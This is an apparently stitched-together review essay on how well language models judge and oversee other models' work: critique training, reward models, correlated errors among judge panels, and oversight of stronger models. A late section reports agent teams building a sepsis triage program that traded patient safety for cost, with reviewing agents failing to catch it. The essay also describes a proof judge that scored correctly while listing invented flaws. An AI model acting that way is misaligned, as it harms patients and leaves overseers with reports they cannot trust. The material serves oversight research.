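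Chen and colleagues think the judging-trained models use fewer tokens because they can tell when their reasoning has gone wrong, so they don't recheck it needlessly. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems. A model trained on judging recovered from these mistakes more often than an untrained model or one trained on solving.

At least some of the improvement in solving may have a simpler explanation. A model asked whether an answer is right can solve the problem itself and compare the answers, so practice at judging includes practice at solving. The two kinds of training would then be more similar than they look.

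### How small a dose can work

Critique fine-tuning gives a model a problem and a solution, then trains it to reproduce a stronger model's critique of the solution. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) used 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used only 600 critiques, all about solutions to a single mathematics problem.

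Other researchers trained judges that reason before giving a verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal et al., 2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 written checks of solutions, using only checks whose verdict on every step matched a human label. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) instead trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts on solutions to competition problems.

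| Training | Dose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yue and Chen | 50,000 critiques | Solving mathematics problems | From 37.8% to 57.1% |
| Wang, Nie and colleagues | 600 critiques | Solving mathematics problems | From 27.3% to 42.2% |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 1,000 checks, with about 8,000 step labels | Finding the first wrong step | Up by more than 70 points for the smallest model |
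| Shi and Jin | Fewer than 20 training steps | Verdicts on 2024 AIME solutions | From 62.5% to more than 80.9% |

Both critique experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they had four tests in common. On those tests, the model averaged 42.9% after training on 50,000 critiques and 40.5% after training on 600 critiques about a single problem. A model can't learn much new mathematics from one problem, so the training must mostly have brought out an ability it already had. The critiques seem to have mattered, because training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered the model's score to 22.9%.

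But these experiments measured how well the Qwen model solved problems, not how well it judged solutions. The model is also unusually easy to improve. Wang, Nie and colleagues cite a study in which even random rewards raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models but not those of other model families. When Wang, Nie and colleagues trained a Llama model on 600 critiques, it gained only 4.2 points. Other researchers used a stricter evaluation and scored the Qwen model at 32.2% before training, which would cut its gain from 14.9 points to 10.

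*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) measured how well a model criticizes solutions. Before training, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters was bad at correcting wrong solutions to AIME problems and often changed right ones to wrong ones. Fine-tuning the model on its own critiques, followed by reinforcement learning, made it much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A stronger model's critiques helped more than its own, so the training probably did more than bring out ability the model already had.

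Much of the 70-point gain that Khalifa and colleagues found came from the models learning to complete the task. Before training, they often gave no usable verdict because they started solving the problem from scratch, repeated themselves endlessly or ran out of tokens. The gain is still evidence that training on 1,000 checks can turn a poor judge into a useful one, but it doesn't show that the models learned to detect errors they had previously missed. Training on 65,000 checks improved the judges further, so 1,000 had not taught them everything they could learn.

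Shi and Jin's judge took fewer than 20 training steps to pass the 80.9% scored by OpenAI's o1-mini, and it eventually reached 94.5%. Such a fast start is hard to explain if the model couldn't already judge answers. However, the judge only had to decide whether the final answer was right, and every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model may just have learned to solve each problem and compare its answer with the one given. Shi and Jin also chose the final version of the judge by its score on these same problems, which may slightly inflate the 94.5%.

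Judging can improve even without changing any weights. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity associated with criticism. Pushing a 32-billion-parameter model's activity along this direction raised its accuracy at finding the first wrong step by 5.2 points, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy by 20.2 points. The model therefore already had some ability it wasn't using, though the gain was modest.

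These small amounts of training all went to models that already had some relevant training. The judges in the last three experiments began as reasoning models, which had already learned from solutions full of checking and correction. Tsui's 5,306 correction examples also helped a model that did not reason before answering, but that experiment measured correction rather than verdicts. So we have good evidence that a little training can improve a reasoning model's verdicts, but weaker evidence that next-token prediction alone provides the underlying ability.

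The form of the training matters as well as the amount. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a judge learned from a copy of the same model that could also see the correct answer. Training failed when the judge imitated the copy's finished verdicts, but it worked when the judge wrote its own verdicts and learned to match the copy's probabilities for each next token. The researchers attribute the failure to exposure bias. However, imitation did work for Khalifa and colleagues.

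### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can recognize that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. OpenAI researchers compared these two abilities in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned models on human examples of three tasks: summarizing some aspect of a text, saying whether a summary had flaws, and criticizing it. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who did not.

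Saunders and colleagues compared a model's verdicts with its critiques by using each to choose between two answers the model had written. For verdicts, they chose the answer that the model considered less likely to be flawed. For critiques, the model criticized both answers, and people rated how serious any valid criticisms were. For summaries, choosing by verdict gave better answers than choosing by critique, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. The models seemed to detect flaws that they couldn't or didn't put into words, though Saunders and colleagues warn that the verdicts may partly have relied on cues such as writing style. For addition, though, critiques worked better than verdicts.

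The opposite problem is a judge that gives the right verdict and invents the reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a model write the proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers trained a judge on these scores with the reward

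reward = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

A judge that scores a worthless proof 0.5 receives a reward of 0.5, and one that scores it 0 receives the full reward of 1, even if every flaw it lists is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to check whether the listed flaws were real, and multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating. The average rating of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its proof scores were no more accurate than before. This suggests that the original judge had often given the right score for bad reasons, although the ratings come from another model, not people.

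*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares how well models trained on different subjects judge their own answers and the reasoning that led to them. Models that solved more problems tended to be better at saying whether their answers were right (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging the reasoning (−0.53). These are correlations across a small set of models, so they don't establish what caused the difference. They are still a reason not to read too much into the result for the 7-billion-parameter model in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which caught up on a test of judging only whether answers were right.

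Labeling training solutions by their final answers can also teach a judge to approve bad reasoning. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), another model reviewed 195 solutions that reached the right answer and found errors in 181. People agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. Some of the 181 may be sound, because the text didn't always fully specify the figure. But a training set that labels all 195 as correct would reward a judge for approving the flawed ones.

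Researchers can label proofs more carefully without having experts read each one. *LeanPRM* (2026) counts a proof as correct only if a formal version passes the Lean proof checker and a model confirms that the written steps match that version. The paper uses 10,264 proofs labeled this way to train a judge with 4 billion parameters.

### New problems, subjects and authors

A trained judge can do well on material like its training examples. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on human verdicts about proofs. The model's accuracy on 292 new proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, compared with 90.4% for people. A judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%. But as the paper acknowledges, the new proofs came from the same distribution as the training proofs, so the result can't show whether the model understood the proofs or relied on learned patterns.

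Harder problems are a better test, and the judge in the geometry study did clearly worse on them. It had trained on easier problems and then scored solutions to 441 problems, most of which a specialized geometry program had failed to solve. The probability that it scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one was about 90% on familiar problems and 82% on the hard ones. The two sets of solutions came from different systems, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the drop.

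The judge had an 82% chance of ranking a pair correctly, but it usually failed to pick out a correct solution when correct ones were rare. For each hard problem, a model wrote 16 solutions, and at least one was right on 68.9% of the problems. Choosing the solution the judge scored highest gave the right answer on only 36.5% of the problems, compared with 33.6% for a majority vote. When exactly one of the 16 solutions was right, the judge ranked it first 14.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% for guessing, so the judge had learned something that carried over.

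Transfer to other subjects looks better, at least for judges that reason. Khalifa and colleagues used their reasoning judge, trained on mathematics, to choose among a model's answers to 86 graduate-level physics questions and its programs for 200 coding problems. It led to 8% better results in physics and 4.5% better in programming than a judge that outputs only a score for each step. The score-only judge had trained on about 712,000 step labels, almost 100 times as many as the reasoning judge. This is evidence against the strict surface-pattern view, although that view does fit the score-only judge, whose choices in physics got worse when it had more answers to choose from.

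After problems with numerical answers, Shi and Jin tested their judge on ten olympiad proofs. It accepted both valid proofs and found flaws in seven of the eight invalid ones. This breakdown is more convincing than the total of nine correct judgments, since a judge that rejected every proof would have been right about eight. The error that Shi and Jin's judge missed was subtle, because the proof relied on an unstated assumption. Sun and colleagues similarly found that models built to judge individual steps still passed many flawed arguments that ended in the right answer.

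Shi and Jin also found that a judge can learn the wrong cue. If every training solution to a hard problem is wrong and every solution to an easy problem is right, the judge can do well by recognizing the problem's difficulty without reading the solution. The judge became more accurate after they removed problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. This is the kind of surface pattern that skeptics worry about, but developers can remove this one.

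Shi and Jin's judge had trained on solutions by one model and was about as accurate on solutions by two stronger ones, DeepSeek-R1 (90.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (89.9%). But Gemini solves most of the problems in this test, so a judge that approved everything would also score well. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o, without special training, to judge solutions by weaker and stronger models. Errors by stronger models were harder to detect, and the share of wrong solutions that GPT-4o rejected fell sharply for the strongest models. We don't know how much training would help with those errors, because the overall accuracy of Shi and Jin's judge doesn't show how many of Gemini's few wrong solutions it caught.

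The clearest negative result comes from Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), who used reinforcement learning to improve models that judge proofs in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. The models' scores on proof-judging tests rose, but when they approved solutions to problems with a final answer, those answers were no more likely to be right than before. The researchers conclude that current models often reward a solution's style or procedure instead of its validity. This is what the surface-pattern view predicts, and it shows that a better score on one judging test doesn't guarantee better judgment on another.

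### Larger and newer models

Work on larger models gives some reason to doubt that they judge well without special training, which might have explained why the gap between practice at solving and practice at judging closed at 7 billion parameters.

In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model to judge programs for competition problems, using about 160,000 programs labeled automatically by running tests. The model approved about 96% of the correct programs throughout this training, while the share of approved programs that were correct rose from 78% to 89%. Its main weakness had been approving wrong programs. It had already seen 2,000 examples of judging before this training, so a model without any such practice might have approved even more of them.

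Zhang and colleagues then trained the model to write programs. It solved about 38% of 456 hard problems, compared with 33% for a version that had skipped the training on judging. But the model trained on judging had also received more training in total. Chen and colleagues kept the total at 1,000 steps, and their 7-billion-parameter model did no better with 400 steps of judging followed by 600 of solving (38.7%) than with solving alone (38.9%). Alternating between the two raised the score to 40.3%, while rewarding both in the same step lowered it to 37.2%.

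*V₁* (2026) trained one model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions, which made it better at solving than solving practice alone did. However, if training includes pairs in which both solutions are wrong, the model may start writing empty or obviously wrong answers, presumably because they are easy to judge. *V₁* prevents this by using only pairs with at least one correct solution.

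DeepSeekMath-V2 is much larger than the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and its developers still found that it needed separate training on judging. When they asked an early version to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when their trained judge could easily find flaws. This resembles the blind spot that Tsui found for errors in a model's own reply. They then changed the reward to

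reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and correctly explains why, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. After this training, the model typically identified the real flaws in the competition proofs it couldn't complete. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a great deal of computation to write, judge and revise proofs.

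This is good evidence that a strong producer can be a poor judge of its own work until developers train it to judge. The amount of judgment training is hard to compare with the other cases because the developers alternated between improving the judge and improving the writer over several rounds. In the last two rounds, the judges labeled new proofs without human help, so training a judge extensively no longer requires many expert verdicts.

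None of the work on larger models repeats Chen and colleagues' comparison of one copy of a model that practices only solving with another that practices only judging. It will also become harder to find a recent model that hasn't practiced judging. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training a Nemotron model for olympiad mathematics on about 100,000 examples. These include proofs, verdicts on proofs and assessments of those verdicts, so the model practices all three before anyone tests how well it judges.

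## What each account predicts for models that oversee other models

An overseer is a model that checks, grades or monitors the work of other models. If models judge answers worse than they produce them, an overseer could approve mistakes in work it could have done correctly itself. The accounts of why models might judge poorly differ on whether this problem will grow or shrink.

An overseer can improve and still catch a smaller share of errors, because the models it oversees improve too. Suppose a developer's current overseer catches 80% of the current model's errors. The next overseer might catch 90% of those errors but only 60% of the next model's. A forecast therefore has to state which model's errors the overseer will judge.

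### What would count against each forecast

If the training-objective account is right, models' judging will lag behind their answering as developers train them harder to produce answers, and it will recover where developers train judging too. Chen and colleagues saw something like this in their smallest models, which improved little at judging when trained to solve problems. The prediction would be wrong if models trained only to solve problems improved at judging about as fast as they improved at solving.

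If models that are good at producing answers already have the ability to judge them, overseers will improve along with the models they oversee, though developers will still need to elicit that ability. A model that reliably solves a type of problem but can't judge solutions to it would be evidence against this account. Its defenders could always reply that nobody has found the right prompt yet, so a fair test would fix the prompts, scoring methods and amount of extra training in advance.

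If the surface-pattern view is right, overseers would approve whatever looks like good work. They would do badly on new kinds of problems and favor a confident, polished style. This view would be less plausible if a judge caught errors in unfamiliar work as often as in familiar work, and gave the same verdicts after an editor tidied up the wrong solutions and made the right ones messier.

### How judging changes with model strength

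In *Variation in Verification*, 14 open models and GPT-4o judged one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each judge's score was the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing would get 50%. Models that solved more problems generally judged better, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, scores leveled off at about 65% even for the strongest judges.

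One reason seems to be that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When judges rejected correct answers to hard problems, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39.1% of the time. Judging this way depends on being able to produce answers, which fits the view that the two abilities improve together. It also means an overseer gives limited help on problems it can't solve.

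Errors by stronger models were much harder to catch. On problems that all the models being judged got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong models tended to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution.

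*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that stronger models' errors were also harder to catch when no language model did the judging. It judged programs with the tests that come with HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, and used a larger set of tests to determine which programs were really correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Polished style can't help a program pass a test, so judges' reactions to surface signs of bad work can't fully explain the trend. Strong models' errors may also be harder to catch because, for example, they affect only unusual cases.

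A stronger author can still leave fewer errors after review. Suppose the weak author is right 50% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers from either. With the rejection rates above, about 25% of the weak author's approved answers would be wrong, compared with 9% of the strong author's. Review would halve the weak author's error rate but lower the strong author's only from 10% to about 9%.

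The evidence that style matters is better in other settings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which strong model judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time but favored longer answers, their own answers, and answers in a particular position. These biases support the surface-pattern forecast, although people also tend to favor longer answers.

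### Newer models and better prompts

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models judged olympiad proofs that models had written and human experts had graded. On the same kind of averaged score, the six ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models lost points mostly by accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the flawed argument and approved it, or filled in a missing step themselves without counting its absence as an error.

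The prompt could matter more than the model. A strict prompt that asked for step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's score by as much as 27.3 points, because it led the model to reject correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues then searched for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With the best single prompt, the model correctly identified 108 of the errors. With a set of 12 prompts, it identified all but three, but this is an easy standard because an error counted as found if any of the 12 prompts exposed it. Some of the prompts also made the model reject many correct proofs.

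A more practical version ran 12 checks and accepted a proof only if it passed at least eight. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the frontier models, even though the researchers had tuned the prompts on a different model. This is good evidence for the forecast that much of the task is drawing out judgment that models already have. It doesn't show where that judgment came from, because these models may have been trained to judge as well as to solve.

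*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) argues that judging hasn't improved as much with scale as production has, and proposes another way to elicit judgments. It uses the probabilities a judge assigns to all possible scores, rather than just the score the judge writes. An answer with a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of an 8 can then rank above one that is almost certain to get a 7.

### Whether training on solving helps judging

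In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared judges before and after the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. Their study covered 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They measured the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers a judge accepts, as Song and colleagues did for models that rated their own answers.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the solver alone. If the judge accepted 60% of the wrong answers, the gain would fall to 9 points.

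After the training, Qwen models solved many more problems. They also became more useful judges of answers from other model families (a family is a developer's series of related models). This counts against the simplest version of the training-objective forecast, in which models get better at producing answers but not at judging them. Some of the improvement may have come from following instructions better, since base models often struggle with any request.

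When the same models judged their own answers, they accepted more of the wrong ones than before, and the gain shrank. This may reflect the predicted lag, but the smaller gain is weak evidence that judgment has become worse. A model that has already removed the errors it can detect will catch few more in a second check, and Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

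Judging also brought larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it.

### When the judge resembles the author

Judges of every size in that study were most useful on average when they judged answers from a different model family than their own. This partly reflects the strength of the models that wrote the answers. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong model's answers, while the other families include many weak models.

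Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separated similarity from strength more carefully. They built on a measure of how far two models' errors overlap beyond chance:

similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

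Nine judge models marked the answers of 39 models to thousands of difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble one another, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

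Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same with other data. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random.

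Kim and colleagues also used each developer's best model as a judge and found that it overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. Their setup made this result nearly automatic, because the judge approved an answer only if it matched the judge's own. A judge that followed the other model's reasoning could in principle recognize a right answer it had failed to find itself.

### How much a panel of judges adds

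If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask several and take a vote. This helps less when judges make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had groups of models choose the better of two responses to each of 400 prompts and compared their choices with reference labels. They estimated how many independent judges a group is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

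where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

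The three leading models came from different companies but made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. Adding the five open models to a panel of six frontier models made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that the three leading models reached alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three leading models. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would matter most for judges that rarely disagree with those labels.

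In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call brought almost no benefit, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. But on graduate-level science questions, the same change raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

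Shared errors don't favor one account over another. Models that learned from the same text could share a misconception or rely on the same misleading cue. They could also fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and its data could not distinguish between explanations such as shared training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions.

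### Outside checks and opinions

An overseer that can run a test or a proof checker doesn't have to rely on its own judgment. Lean checked the proof in the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so successes like that one are weak evidence of how well models would judge an essay, a research plan or an ordinary written proof, which have no such checker.

Outside checks have limits too. A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. Naik and colleagues note that translating ordinary proofs into formal ones is still difficult because ordinary proofs are ambiguous. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, which is how 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed.

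*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) examined whether a larger model could replace a fixed checking program on questions about cause and effect. A judge with 12 billion parameters gave its highest score to 78% of the proposed answers. One with 72 billion spread its scores more widely and wrote detailed criticisms, but choosing answers by its scores was no more accurate than taking the most common answer. Better choices could have improved accuracy only a little, because only 23.1% of the questions had a correct answer among those proposed. Even so, the result suggests that a model can write detailed criticisms without being a good judge.

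### Models that review other models' work

Model judges already do much of the reviewing in AI research. Naik and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini mark the errors in their 140 flawed proofs and checked a random 15 of its annotations themselves. Hossain and colleagues describe training other models on model judges' choices between responses.

Models are also commonly used to review code. Iyengar analyzed a reviewer model that rated code changes for 492 real software issues. An agent, a model that works through a task by itself, wrote the changes. With one attempt per issue, discarding every change rated below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the reviewer also rejected good changes. A strict reviewer became useful when there were several attempts to choose from. In practice, an agent could revise a rejected change, so the loss might be smaller.

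*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested reviews within teams of agents. It followed up on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less safely. In one of the new tasks, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

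Programs built by a team running on Mythos Preview caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than those built by a single agent, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so stronger models were not consistently better or worse at working in teams.

The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's work. They tried separate reviewers, peer review among the programmers, and review by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the prompt told reviewers to test how the work affected the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it.

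This failure may have little to do with the ability to judge. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program, notice that it missed sepsis cases, or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. That analysis relies on another model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labeled the behaviors from the transcripts. It also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels.

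### Testing an overseer before relying on it

Under every account, developers should not infer how well a model will oversee others from how well it solves problems. They should test it on errors made by the models it will oversee. Artificial errors are easier to collect but can give misleading results, as Wu and colleagues found with Sudoku.

Real errors by strong models are hard to collect. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a developer needs about 5,000 answers with trustworthy labels to find 100 errors. The test should also report separately how many right answers the overseer accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects, because an overseer that approved everything this model wrote would be right 98% of the time without catching any errors.

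These measurements go out of date when a different model writes the answers. Iyengar found that, with a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models passed a stronger model's wrong answers more often than a weaker model's. The difference disappeared when each answering model had its own passing score, set so that 90% of its right answers passed. A developer needs labeled answers from the new model to make this adjustment.

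A developer who uses a panel of judges should measure how often they miss the same errors, because three approvals may provide little more evidence than one. The developer should also test fact-checking overseers on answers that used to be correct, because the models that Davidson and colleagues trained on updated facts kept accepting the outdated answers.
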